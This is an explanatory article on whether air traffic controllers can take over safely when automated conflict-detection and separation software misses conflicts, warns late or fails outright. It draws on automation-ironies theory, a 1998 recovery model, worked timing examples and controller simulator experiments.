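# Can air traffic controllers recover when automated separation fails?

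## What a controller must do when the automation fails

Automated separation assurance is software that predicts when aircraft will come too close to one another and works out a change of course, height or speed to keep them apart. Some versions propose the change to an air traffic controller for approval, and others send it straight to the aircraft. Controllers have traditionally done this work by eye and by radio. The main reason for automating it is that traffic is growing and one person can keep track of only so many aircraft. The usual plan is for the controller to separate the traffic by hand if the software fails. This assumes that someone who has been watching a machine do the job can resume it in the minute or two before two aircraft get too close.

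### The ordinary job

Controlled airspace is divided into sectors, blocks of sky each managed by one controller or a small team. In en-route airspace, where aircraft cruise between airports, controllers using radar usually keep every pair of aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. (A nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres, and a knot is one nautical mile an hour.) These distances are called the separation minimum. Only one of them is required, so one airliner can pass directly over another with 1,000 feet between them. A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft have neither. Two airliners at the same height and 4.9 nautical miles apart have lost separation, but they are still a long way from colliding. A conflict is a prediction that two aircraft will lose separation if neither changes course, height or speed.

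The US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), written at the request of the Federal Aviation Administration, describes the controller's main job as keeping the aircraft in a sector safely apart, as efficiently as possible. Controllers at the time used a radar display showing each aircraft's height, speed, destination and track; flight strips with each flight's history and plan; weather reports; and the radio.

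In practice, the controller works in a cycle. The controller scans the display aircraft by aircraft and detects conflicts by mentally projecting two tracks forward to see whether they meet at the same height at the same time. To resolve a conflict, the controller chooses which aircraft to move and how to move it without putting it in the path of a third, then radios the instruction, which the pilot reads back. The controller then checks that the aircraft actually turned, because pilots can mishear and sometimes can't comply. Each cycle also helps with the next, because a controller who has just turned a flight north knows without looking that it is going north.

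The panel considered controllers very effective at solving problems when they have accurate information that stays in view. It listed their weak points as monitoring for rare, unexpected events, seeing what they expect to see, projecting complicated flight paths through space and time, and holding information in working memory. The fallback plan relies on abilities from the weak list. A controller who supervises separation software spends the shift monitoring for a rare event, and when it comes must quickly project flight paths from whatever is in memory.

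### Missed conflicts, late warnings and outages

"The automation fails" covers at least three situations, and they ask different things of the controller.

In a missed conflict, the software fails to detect or resolve a conflict and gives no sign that it has failed. Nothing on the display prompts the controller to look at one pair of aircraft rather than another, so the controller must detect the conflict unaided, despite having good reason to believe that the software is handling detection. The National Research Council panel gave the example of a cruise ship whose satellite navigation failed silently because of a sensor problem and took the ship slowly off course. The crew did not check their other sources of position information, and the ship ran aground off Nantucket.

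A late warning is a different problem. The alert identifies the two aircraft in conflict, so the controller doesn't have to search for them, but has less time to act. An alert that would be routine ten minutes ahead may be useless with forty seconds left.

Setting the software to warn earlier would cause more false alarms, because predictions get less accurate the further ahead they reach. The panel used a calculation from the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and colleagues to show how easily false alarms can outnumber real ones. In the example, one situation in a thousand is hazardous, and an alarm catches 99.9 percent of the hazardous situations but also sounds in 5.9 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 situations, 100 are hazardous, and the alarm catches practically all of them. It also sounds in about 5,900 harmless ones. Fewer than 2 percent of the alarms are real, and a controller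 who has learned this by experience may be slow to act on a real one. Pilots had a similar problem when cockpit warnings of terrain and nearby traffic were first introduced, because bugs produced so many false alarms that crews tended to trust the systems less than they should have.

Finally, in an outage, the automation stops altogether, usually with an alarm, and the controller knows at once that something is wrong. But any pair of aircraft might need attention, so the controller has to rebuild a picture of the entire sector while the aircraft keep moving. The severity depends heavily on when the outage happens. As the panel pointed out, a radar failure in a saturated sector at rush hour is far more severe than the same failure in an empty one at three in the morning. It also depends on which other systems have failed. Loss of power can take out several together, including those the controller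 would need to recover.

The panel noted a trade-off in all of these cases. An abrupt failure leaves little time to prepare, but people notice it. A gradual one, such as a radar slowly losing resolution, can go unnoticed for a long time. An intermittent fault is hard to diagnose because it doesn't last long enough for anyone to confirm it.

### Why watching is poor preparation

At the moment of takeover, a controller needs what researchers call situation awareness, which has three levels. The lowest is perception, such as knowing that flight A is at 35,000 feet, heading east at 480 knots. The next is comprehension, such as recognising that flight B is at the same height and heading west on the same line. The highest is projection, such as predicting that they will be 5 miles apart in three minutes. A person can have the lower levels without the higher ones, for example by reading every label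 on the screen correctly without realising that two of the flights must be considered together. In *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control*, Endsley and Rodgers (1994) treated this awareness as fundamental to the work and the basis of a controller's decisions, and analysed the job goal by goal to identify the information controllers need.

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of what happens to that awareness, and to the skill behind it, when a machine does the work. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mostly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest, typically monitoring the machine and taking over when it goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that both tasks are hard for a person who does nothing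 else.

An experienced plant operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with very few actions, while a novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Physical skills, especially timing, deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become something like a novice again. Yet operators are called to take over when the process is misbehaving and needs unusual actions and more skill than average. Knowledge also becomes slower to retrieve when people seldom use it. Bainbridge recorded a worry that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

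The part of the argument most relevant to air traffic concerns a shorter timescale. An operator who is controlling a process keeps a mental picture of it, made up more of predictions and past decisions than of raw readings. This picture takes time to build, and Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act quickly without that preparation can act only on minimal information. Operators can sometimes avoid this problem by shutting a plant down, but Bainbridge gives an aircraft in flight as an example of a process that can't be shut down.

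People are also poor at monitoring. Bainbridge, citing vigilance studies, wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. So an alarm has to do the monitoring, and then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the computer has the job because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person, no person can check its decisions as it makes them. A person can at most judge whether they look acceptable.

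Bainbridge also pointed out that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for its effects until they are beyond control, and concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously." By that design rule, an outage that sets off an alarm is a better kind of failure, and a missed conflict is the worst.

*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument based on other people's studies, with no measurements of controllers, and not all of it applies directly to air traffic control. The decay of fine motor timing matters less because separating aircraft depends mostly on judgement and speech. The half-hour limit applies to watching a source on which little happens. A busy radar display shows plenty of activity, but the software errors the controller is supposed to catch are rare. The point about the working picture applies almost unchanged.

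Experiments since then have supported the general claim. People who have been watching automation instead of doing the task are worse at noticing a failure and taking over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied people doing a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning, and then made the system fail. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The amount of control people had kept while the system was working was a major factor in how much awareness they retained. Endsley and Kiris considered several possible causes, including complacency and poorer feedback, and judged the shift from active to passive processing the most likely. People who only watch don't have to think about the situation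 as they would when choosing an action. The experiment led to later studies that vary the degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does, to find the point at which people lose awareness.

The task was not air traffic control, and the measured effect was on decision time, so we can't tell from the result how many seconds a controller would lose. The result is consistent with an earlier laboratory study by Wickens and Kessel, described in the review *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (2017), in which operators removed from control reacted more slowly and less accurately. The National Research Council panel cited 1997 research by Isaac that linked the automatic updating of flight strips to a loss of situation awareness when the radar failed. Writing on the strips seems to have been one of the ways controllers kept their picture of the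 traffic current. More recently, *Human control of AI systems* has extended the concern to people who supervise AI, arguing that the complexity of the tasks AI can take on makes the problem more urgent.

As automation becomes more reliable, it fails less often, but people are also less likely to catch each failure. The panel described work by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people caught fewer failures when a highly and consistently reliable automated system performed a task than when they performed it by hand. The gap was largest when they had other tasks to attend to.

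Another experiment suggests that part of the deficit is easy to reverse. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people fly a simulator with several tasks, while automation watched the engines for malfunctions. In the middle of the session, they handed the engine task back to the person for 10 minutes. After the automation resumed, people detected its failures about 66 percent better than before, and the benefit lasted about 20 minutes. A lost skill doesn't come back in 10 minutes, so the participants must have regained mostly attention and an up-to-date picture of the situation. Skill fades more slowly, and researchers have had to measure its loss separately.

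### The 1998 recovery model

The National Research Council panel tried to combine these pieces into one model of how automation affects recovery. The model is a diagram of influences, with plus and minus signs on the arrows, and runs roughly as follows.

1. Automation raises the capacity of the airspace, which is one of the main reasons for introducing it. Traffic density may rise as well. It need not: software that spreads out bunches of aircraft can add capacity without any crowding.
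2. Traffic probably becomes more complex, because flights leave the standard routes for paths that suit the individual aircraft and differ from day to day.
3. Situation awareness can move either way. Complex traffic lowers it directly, and dense traffic lowers it by adding to the controller's workload. Clearer displays can raise it, and so can software that takes over routine work and leaves the controller with attention to spare.
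4. Manual skill in whatever the software now does declines with disuse.
5. Lower awareness and weaker skill together lengthen the recovery response time, the time a controller needs to notice a failure, understand the traffic and act.
6. Meanwhile denser traffic shortens the time available. Aircraft that fly closer together reach each other sooner, and there are fewer safe places to send them. In the extreme case there are none.

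Safety then depends on a subtraction:

$$\text{margin} = \text{time available} - \text{recovery response time}$$

The panel plotted recovery response time and the time available against the level of automation. As automation increases, recovery response time rises and the time available falls. Past the point where the curves cross, a failure leads to a loss of separation even if the controller does everything right.

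The curves were hypothetical. The panel had no data from which to draw either, though it called the one for recovery time plausible. According to the National Research Council summary, nobody knew well how much controllers' skills decline with disuse. The model also doesn't settle the direction of every effect. If better displays raise awareness by more than dense traffic lowers it, the recovery-time curve could stay flat or even dip for a while. Working software gives controllers more time, and developers in the 1990s expected tools that would identify conflicts 20 minutes or more ahead. But controllers lose that extra time when the software misses a conflict, finds it late or stops, and they still have to handle the denser traffic that the software made possible.

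The model is useful for identifying which quantities researchers would have to measure. The panel asked for studies of how long people take to respond to improbable emergencies, and warned that response times from simulators must be interpreted carefully because participants know that something could happen. It also cautioned policy makers that a model using the median response time can produce very different results from one using the slowest. Response times vary with the individual, the presence of a colleague who can help, the complexity of the airspace, and familiarity with the emergency procedure.

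The National Research Council panel recommended that, for tasks with much uncertainty and risk, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred action, unless the design prevents the loss of vigilance, awareness and skill. It also recommended designing systems so that recovery from a failure does not depend on skills that are likely to degrade. That second recommendation is hard to reconcile with the study's premise that a controller must be able to intervene, and even assume manual control, when the automation fails, because separating traffic by hand is the skill most likely to degrade under automated separation. The panel's partial answer was recurrent training wherever manual recovery remains necessary. Bainbridge had already observed that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the largest investment in training.

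### Two aircraft head-on

A few tens of seconds make a large difference to the margin. If two airliners fly towards each other at the same height, each at 480 knots, they close at 960 knots, or 16 nautical miles a minute. They are 53 miles apart (5 miles plus three times 16) three minutes before they lose 5-mile separation, and 21 miles apart one minute before.

Suppose the software has missed the conflict and the controller needs 70 seconds from the moment it becomes visible: 30 to notice it, 20 to decide what to do, 10 to transmit the instruction and 10 for the pilot to respond. These times are illustrative assumptions. The controller turns one aircraft by 30 degrees. If we ignore the time spent turning, the aircraft then moves sideways at 480 × sin 30° = 240 knots, or 4 miles a minute, so it takes 75 seconds to gain 5 miles.

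The aircraft begins to turn after 70 seconds, and the rest of the recovery takes another 75, for a total of 145 seconds. If the controller has three minutes before separation is lost, the recovery succeeds with 35 seconds to spare. If the controller has only one minute, separation is lost 10 seconds before the aircraft begins to turn. When the turn begins, the two aircraft are 2.3 miles apart and less than 9 seconds from meeting.

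The sum is slightly too strict because the aircraft do not need the full 5 miles of sideways separation until they are nearly abreast. The exact geometry gives the closest approach for each case, and the last column shows what happens if the controller is half a minute slower.

| Time before loss of separation | Distance apart | Closest approach, turn after 70 seconds | Closest approach, turn after 100 seconds |
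|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 53 miles | 8.9 miles | 6.8 miles |
| 2 minutes | 37 miles | 4.7 miles | 2.7 miles |
| 1 minute | 21 miles | 0.6 miles | They meet before the turn |

On these assumptions the break-even point is just over two minutes of warning. A real turn would require more, because an airliner banking at 25 degrees takes nearly half a minute to turn 30 degrees. This adds about 14 seconds compared with an instant change of course. A change of height can be quicker. At an assumed 2,000 feet a minute, a descent gains the required 1,000 feet in 30 seconds, which is soon enough if the controller has two minutes' warning. With one minute's warning, no manoeuvre would be in time, because the human response alone takes 70 seconds.

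The panel's warning about medians also applies here. With three minutes available, the turn works for any controller who gets a pilot response within about 126 seconds. If the typical time is 70 seconds, the system will look safe in a study that reports the median, even though a controller who takes 130 seconds will lose separation.

Denser traffic makes recovery harder in two ways. Another aircraft may be in the airspace the controller wants to use for a turn. Several conflicts may also occur at once, so some aircraft have to wait even if the controller handles each conflict as quickly as usual. Suppose an outage leaves the controller with two identical head-on pairs, both three minutes from losing separation, and the controller deals with them one after the other, taking 70 seconds for each. The first pair passes 8.9 miles apart. The second pair doesn't turn until 140 seconds after the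 outage and passes 4.1 miles apart, which is a loss of separation.

Head-on conflicts leave the controller the least time. Aircraft of the same speed that cross at right angles close at a little over 11 miles a minute, and one that slowly overtakes another may leave the controller a quarter of an hour.

### When to step in

The example measures time from when the conflict becomes visible and is based on the assumption that a controller who sees trouble will act. But a controller supervising automation must first decide whether there is a problem, or whether the automation or the pilots are already handling the situation. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, looked at how controllers would make that decision.

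The study looked at "free flight", a 1990s proposal under which pilots would choose their own routes and take more responsibility for keeping clear of each other. Controllers would become managers by exception, stepping in only when something went wrong. No such system existed, so Dekker and Woods wrote incidents that could happen in one. They explained the future rules to a pilot, an airline dispatcher and four working controllers with an average of nearly 14 years' experience. All six then worked together to solve the incidents in front of a mock radar picture.

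In the incident that the paper describes at length, two streams of traffic cross and one aircraft signals that its radio has failed. Its height reporting has also failed, just after the crew announced a climb, so nobody knows how high it is or where it will go. The group first proposed to take every incoming aircraft under direct control with 5-mile spacing, but others objected that this would be a mad scramble. Having every pilot announce each manoeuvre in advance would swamp a controller who was already busy. Taking control of only the leading aircraft would mix controlled and uncontrolled traffic in the same airspace, which might make matters worse. They considered broadcasting a warning but had nothing definite to put in it. In the end, one controller asked whether they had to do anything, and another remarked that the pilots would have a better view of the silent aircraft on their own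 collision-avoidance displays.

Dekker and Woods concluded that the supervisor is in a double bind. Early on, there is little evidence of whether a problem exists or which aircraft it will involve. An early intervention therefore has to be broad, which disrupts flights that may have been safe and adds to the controller's workload. By the time the evidence is good, the situation has deteriorated, and the controller has to give detailed orders to a few aircraft in whatever time is left. Checking whether to act also uses up time for acting, so in the head-on example, a supervisor who takes a minute to confirm that the software has missed the conflict turns the three-minute case into the two-minute one.

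Dekker and Woods doubted that experience would teach controllers when to step in. After a late intervention ends in a close call, controllers tend to step in earlier. But early interventions remove the evidence of whether there was anything to fix, so they start to look unnecessary and controllers drift back towards waiting. An alarm doesn't solve the problem either, because designers must then choose when it sounds, and they typically set the threshold too early or too late. It also leaves the system with only two states, fully automatic before the alarm and fully manual after it. Dekker and Woods preferred a machine that continuously shows how hard it is working to keep things on target, so that the supervisor can look into a growing difficulty before it becomes an emergency.

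The study provides limited evidence about performance. Six people worked as one group, and the study produced a transcript and annotated pictures but no response times. It also concerned pilots who separate themselves, whereas a controller who supervises software on the ground might at least have a full set of flight plans to consult. Dekker and Woods used static radar pictures and set no time limit because they wanted the group to explore as many courses of action as possible. The lack of a time limit makes the outcome more telling in one respect, because the group still could not agree on when or how to step in.

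## Experienced controllers with a conflict aid that misses

In the 1980s the Federal Aviation Administration was planning software that would alert controllers to coming conflicts and later suggest solutions. Its planners accepted that the software would miss some conflicts and that controllers would have to stay alert for them. Nobody knew whether people who mostly watched could do that. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, tried to find out at the agency's medical research institute in Oklahoma City. Their results mostly did not support their prediction that people with a computer aid would come to depend on it and get worse at catching whatever it missed, especially late in a session.

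### Students as the backup

Forty university students with no air traffic training watched a simulated radar display for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two diagonal paths that never crossed, eight on each path. A label beside each aircraft showed its height and speed. Occasionally a label changed so that two aircraft on the same path were at the same height. Nothing flashed, so a student without help could find the pair only by repeatedly comparing heights. The student then had to judge whether the two aircraft were closing on each other. The student had 90 seconds to do all this before the label changed back.

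Half the students had an aid that posted a message whenever it detected a same-height pair. Thackray and Touchstone told them that the aid would miss a few pairs and that catching those was an important part of the job. Over the two hours there were 24 same-height pairs, 12 of them real conflicts. The aid missed two of the 24 pairs, both real conflicts. One miss came about midway through the first half-hour and the other in the last 10 to 15 minutes. The other 20 students saw the same traffic with no aid.

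| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Early missed conflict: students who caught it | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Early missed conflict: average time to detect | 28.2 seconds | 14.1 seconds |
| Late missed conflict: students who caught it | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Late missed conflict: average time to detect | 26.0 seconds | 23.9 seconds |

Overall, the students with the aid caught 87.5 percent of the conflicts it missed, and the students without it caught 90 percent of the same conflicts. The aid slowed students down at the early miss. They took 14 seconds longer on average, twice as long as the students without it, though a few very slow detections pulled their average up. Two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each close nearly 4 miles in 14 seconds. By the end of the session the gap had almost closed, mainly because the students without the aid had slowed down. Across all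 the same-height pairs, the average detection time for students without the aid rose from 19.8 seconds in the first hour to 30.4 in the second.

The experiment found no sign of complacency in the number of conflicts caught, but it was too small to rule out a large effect. With 20 students in each group, the late result is consistent with the aid having lowered detection by about 30 percentage points or raised it by 20. Both groups rated their effort and attentiveness similarly, and Thackray and Touchstone suspected that the students had stayed alert because they saw themselves as the backup. The two researchers thought a definite answer might require long field studies with rare failures inserted into real or highly realistic work.

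### Free flight

Interest in the question grew in the 1990s with free flight, the proposal that Dekker and Woods put to their group of controllers. Donald Weitzman, of the contractor TRW, described the plan in a chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999), a volume from a 1998 conference. Pilots would choose their route, height and speed without needing clearance. Satellite navigation would give each aircraft its exact position, a data link would broadcast that position to everyone nearby, and a cockpit display would show the surrounding traffic. Controllers would impose restrictions only where airspace was congested, an airport was short of capacity or safety seemed to be at risk. They would also serve as the backup if the technology failed.

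Like Bainbridge, Weitzman objected to leaving people only to monitor the automation and take over from it. Weitzman added that controllers can overrule a machine's solution only if they understand both the traffic and how the machine reached its answer. Without that understanding, their only sensible choice is to accept the solution. The National Research Council panel pointed out that much of the automation then being offered was meant to raise efficiency without changing safety, and that careless implementation could still reduce safety.

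Early simulations of free flight gave conflicting results on how hard it would be for controllers. Endsley, Mogford and Stein found in 1997 that American civilian controllers reported a higher workload and tended to make more errors when pilots left their planned route without first telling them. In the same year, Hilburn and colleagues found that British military controllers reported, if anything, less workload under free flight than under conventional control when traffic was heavy. British military pilots typically don't file flight plans, so their controllers are used to not knowing where an aircraft will go next. Some of the difficulty in the American results may therefore come from unfamiliarity, which practice could reduce.

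Galster, Duley and colleagues (2001), in *Air Traffic Controller Performance and Workload Under Mature Free Flight*, simulated the end stage of the plan, in which aircraft keep themselves apart. Ten working en-route controllers took part, most from the Washington centre, with an average of 12 years' experience. They worked 30-minute sessions in an invented sector with a 50-mile radius, containing either 11 aircraft (moderate traffic) or 17 (heavy traffic). They had to accept aircraft into the sector, hand them off to the next one, tick off each waypoint a flight passed and call out any pair of aircraft they expected to lose separation. Galster and colleagues wanted a worst case, so they gave the controllers no conflict aid and no information about the pilots' intentions.

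After two sessions without conflicts, five of the controllers worked a session with conflicts in moderate traffic and the other five worked one in heavy traffic. Each of these sessions contained two losses of separation and four cases in which an aircraft changed height or speed to avoid another. In moderate traffic, the controllers failed to foresee 10 percent of the losses of separation and missed 70 percent of the developing conflicts that the pilots resolved themselves. In heavy traffic, the figures were 50 percent and 85 percent.

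The percentages are less certain than they sound because they come from only ten conflicts at each traffic level, two for each of five controllers. The main result is therefore one miss against five. If we treat the conflicts as independent, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. Other measures showed the same pattern, though. In the sessions without conflicts, controllers failed to tick off 5 percent of waypoints in moderate traffic and 32 percent in heavy traffic, and they rated their workload much higher in heavy traffic. They were evidently dropping less important work to cope.

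When controllers in heavy traffic predicted a loss of separation, they did so an average of 145 seconds ahead, compared with 196 seconds in moderate traffic. In the head-on example, a controller needs about 115 seconds after noticing the conflict to decide, transmit, wait for the pilot and gain 5 miles of separation. In heavy traffic, that leaves an average of about 30 seconds to spare, and only for conflicts the controller noticed.

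### Watching compared with controlling

Galster and colleagues had no condition in which the controllers ran the traffic themselves. Their results therefore can't separate the effect of monitoring from the effect of having 17 aircraft on the screen. Metzger and Parasuraman made that comparison in a 2001 paper, *The Role of the Air Traffic Controller in Future Air Traffic Management*. A summary of it, *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, gives the main figures. (It counts 14 controllers, while the paper's abstract counts 18.)

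Every controller worked both as an active controller, who detected conflicts and issued instructions to resolve them, and as a monitor, who only clicked a button to report them. Metzger and Parasuraman used the same traffic for both roles, but rotated the sector and changed the call signs, routes and waypoints so that it would look new. Any difference in performance should then come from the role and not from one set of conflicts being harder to see. The traffic levels again averaged 11 and 17 aircraft.

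Whether controllers were actively controlling or only monitoring made no significant difference to how many conflicts they missed. They missed about 15 percent of potential conflicts in moderate traffic and 65 percent in heavy traffic. The role did affect how early they noticed conflicts. Active controllers flagged a conflict 251 seconds ahead on average, and monitors 197 seconds ahead. This delay came entirely from heavy traffic, where monitors were almost two minutes later than active controllers.

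The head-on example needs about two minutes of warning, so a two-minute delay could use up the whole margin. But the estimate is weaker if the averages leave out conflicts that nobody reported, as those of Galster and colleagues do, because in heavy traffic they would then cover only the roughly one third of conflicts that controllers found.

Metzger and Parasuraman also tested what the controllers remembered. Active controllers recalled 17 percent of aircraft heights correctly and monitors recalled 6 percent, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Both figures are low for people who keep aircraft apart by height. Perhaps controllers don't memorize a flight's height once they have judged the flight safe, and look it up again if they need it. If so, this memory test measures only part of their situation awareness.

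The monitoring controllers in this experiment watched pilots separate themselves, and no software made the decisions. Metzger and Parasuraman considered this equivalent to automated separation because the controller has lost authority over separation in both cases, and they connected the delay with the out-of-the-loop problem. They did not test this equivalence, and a controller may well trust a pilot and a computer differently.

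### Giving controllers an aid

If heavy traffic makes people miss half or more of the conflicts, an obvious remedy is software that also looks for them. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) reviewed two such tools for the Federal Aviation Administration, both already used by American en-route controllers. Conflict Alert projects each aircraft's current speed and heading forward. It warns of a loss of separation two or three minutes ahead by flashing the labels on the radar display. Conflict Probe also uses flight plans and controller-approved route changes, and it can warn up to 20 minutes ahead. It showed its warnings as coloured numbers on a second display beside the radar. Rein and colleagues observed that a controller working alone under pressure would probably look at the second display very little or not at all.

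Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested how an aid that predicts conflicts between aircraft affects experienced controllers, and what happens when the aid is wrong. All participants were at full performance level, the American grade for controllers who have completed training and work without supervision. They managed simulated free-flight traffic with and without the aid.

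In the first experiment, the aid was reliable. It improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload, both of which the studies of unaided monitoring had given good reason to want.

In Metzger and Parasuraman's second experiment, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better by hand than with the aid. Thackray and Touchstone had predicted this result in 1989 but found little evidence of it. Metzger and Parasuraman found it in qualified professionals, who had the same radar picture whether or not the aid was running.

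Controllers who missed the conflict probably did so because they were looking at the radar display less, although the aircraft were visible on it. Eye tracking showed that they had looked at the display less often with the aid than when they worked by hand. This fits the attention explanation better than loss of skill, since controllers don't forget how to spot a conflict within one session.

It also suggests putting the aid's output where controllers should already be looking. Parasuraman and Metzger (2005), in *Integrated Automation Enhances Air Traffic Controller Conflict Detection Performance Under Free Flight*, applied this idea with an aid built into the main radar display. They were concerned that typing and reading data-link messages in heavy traffic would draw controllers' eyes away from the radar. They compared simple visual, enhanced visual, and combined visual and sound warnings,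 expecting sound to bring the eyes back sooner. According to the paper's title, the integrated aid improved detection. But a warning can direct attention only to a conflict the software has found. When the software misses one, better placement helps only if it keeps the controller's eyes on the radar in general.

Rovira and Parasuraman (2010), in *Transitioning to Future Air Traffic Management*, tested twelve fully qualified controllers in four 30-minute scenarios each. Some of the aircraft separated themselves, and the controllers were responsible for the others. With a reliable aid, the controllers detected conflicts faster and more accurately than they did manually. Detection fell to 25 percent when the aid missed conflicts and to 50 percent when it raised false alarms. Designers can usually reduce misses by making an aid more sensitive, but this produces more false alarms. These figures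 suggest that the change would improve detection but still leave controllers with a serious problem.

### An aid can help overall and still hurt when it fails

These results are compatible with an aid that makes the airspace safer. Suppose a controller working by hand catches a share $m$ of all conflicts. The aid catches a share $r$, the controller acts on every alert, and the controller catches a share $q$ of the conflicts that the aid misses. The share caught with the aid is

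$$r + (1 - r)\,q$$

and the aid is an improvement when

$$r > \frac{m - q}{1 - q}.$$

Suppose a controller catches 80 of every 100 conflicts by hand, and an aid catches 95. If the controller catches only a quarter of the conflicts the aid misses, the two together catch about 96. But of the five conflicts the aid misses, the controller catches about one, and would have caught four by hand. With these assumed numbers, the aid has to catch more than 73 percent of conflicts for the two together to catch more than the controller would alone.

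Rein and colleagues pooled 12 studies of people working with imperfect automation to look for a break-even point of this kind. They estimated that an aid starts to help once about 65 percent of its responses are correct. The confidence interval ran from 39 to 72 percent, so the figure is only a rough guide, and the studies covered many tasks besides air traffic control.

An aid's accuracy also depends on which correct answers are counted. Seventeen aircraft make 136 possible pairs. If two of the pairs are in conflict and the aid finds one, with no false alarms, it is right about 135 of the 136 pairs, or 99 percent, but it has missed half the conflicts. Rein and colleagues had this difficulty with Conflict Probe itself, which scored above the 65 percent mark when they counted all the harmless pairs it correctly left alone and below it when they counted none. Controllers generally thought the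 software raised too many false alerts.

The formula also leaves out the denser traffic included in the 1998 recovery model. The jump in misses between 11 and 17 aircraft suggests that if an aid brings more aircraft into a sector, the controller's unaided performance will probably get worse as well.

### Why the students did better

The 1989 result looks less like an outlier when we compare detection times as well as the number of missed conflicts. The students with the aid were slower to detect the conflict it missed early on, and the monitors in the 2001 experiment were slower in heavy traffic, but neither group missed significantly more conflicts. The students had 90 seconds to find two matching altitudes on paths with only eight aircraft, and they took less than 30 seconds on average. A tighter deadline might have turned some of the slow detections into misses.

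The students also had much less to do than the controllers in Galster and colleagues' simulator. Apart from the height task, the students only had to watch for labels that had lost their height reading, while the controllers also had to accept and hand off flights and keep the electronic strips up to date. In the laboratory work that the National Research Council panel described, Parasuraman and colleagues had found that people neglect reliable automation most when other tasks compete for their attention. The students had enough spare attention to keep checking the aid's work, but much of the aid's value to a busy controller is that it lets them stop checking.

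The instructions may also have mattered. Thackray and Touchstone explicitly told the students that the aid would miss conflicts and that finding them was their job, and then had it miss one within the first half-hour. By the late miss, anyone who had begun to rely on the aid had already seen it fail, which could explain why the aid hurt performance only at the early miss. Experience probably matters too, but it is hard to say whether it helps or hurts. Professionals scan more efficiently than students, but they may also be quicker to hand over a task that a tool seems to do well.

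No experiment varied these factors one at a time between students and controllers, so the explanation remains a guess. The differences in traffic and competing tasks seem the most likely causes, because other studies found that each matters.

### From the simulator to a working sector

Experiments on rare failures must trade realism against the amount of data. Participants learn to expect failures if the aid fails often, but an aid that fails only once gives a single yes-or-no result per participant. The later studies chose realism, which was reasonable, since the first conflict the aid misses matters most in service. Experiments that repeat the failure within a session measure how people adapt to an aid they know to be faulty. With so few results, however, a few individuals can change the overall finding. If each of Rovira and Parasuraman's 12 controllers met one missed conflict, 25 percent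 would be three people.

A single failure in a short session is already a far higher failure rate than a working controller should ever see. The 1989 aid missed a conflict every hour on average, and a real aid that did so would be very unlikely to stay in use. The experiments therefore probably overestimate how closely controllers would pay attention at work, because participants in a study expect something to happen and none of them has watched the aid work faultlessly for months. Rovira and Parasuraman's controllers spent a total of two hours on their scenarios, which is long enough for attention to drift but too short for habits to form.

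Other features of the experiments make them too pessimistic. The controllers worked under rules they had never used on the job, and those in Galster and colleagues' study worked in a fictional sector. They had no colleague beside them and, in the free-flight studies without aids, did not know where the pilots meant to go. Metzger and Parasuraman's test of their aid also simulated free flight, without fixed routes to help controllers predict where aircraft would meet. A controller supervising separation software on familiar routes, with flight plans available, should spot a missed conflict more easily.

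We can't add up these biases to get a corrected miss rate for a real sector. We can be more confident about the direction of the effect than its size, because both studies that made an aid fail with professional controllers found that they detected fewer conflicts with the faulty aid than without it. Measuring how many fewer would take the long field trials that Thackray and Touchstone asked for, but those would mean deliberately planting missed conflicts among real flights or keeping controllers in a simulator for months.

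## Experiments comparing degrees of automation

The controllers who missed more conflicts with a faulty aid were using software that only pointed conflicts out. Other separation software also works out a manoeuvre, and some sends it to the aircraft. If people recover badly because they have been watching instead of working, software that leaves them less to do should make recovery harder. Several experiments have tested this by giving people different amounts of help with the same kind of traffic and then making the help fail.

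### The four stages of a task

Most of these experiments use a scheme that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. It divides a task into four stages, and a machine can take over some or all of them. In air traffic control they look like this:

1. **Information acquisition** is gathering and sorting the raw data. A display that colours aircraft by height does part of this.
2. **Information analysis** is working out what the data mean. Software that highlights two aircraft because their paths will bring them too close has done the analysis.
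3. **Decision and action selection** is choosing what to do, such as recommending that one of the two aircraft climb 1,000 feet.
4. **Action implementation** is doing it. The software sends the climb instruction itself.

Machines also differ in how much they do within a stage, which is called the level of automation. When choosing an action, for example, a machine may offer the controller several options, offer only one, or carry out its own choice unless the controller vetoes it. Researchers combine the stage and the level into the degree of automation, which is higher when the machine works at later stages or does more within a stage.

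This scale ranks systems by degree of automation but doesn't measure how much more automated one system is than another. It also can't rank some pairs, such as software that does all of the analysis but recommends nothing and software that does a little analysis and sometimes recommends a turn.

### Colour coding, highlighting, advice and automatic resolution

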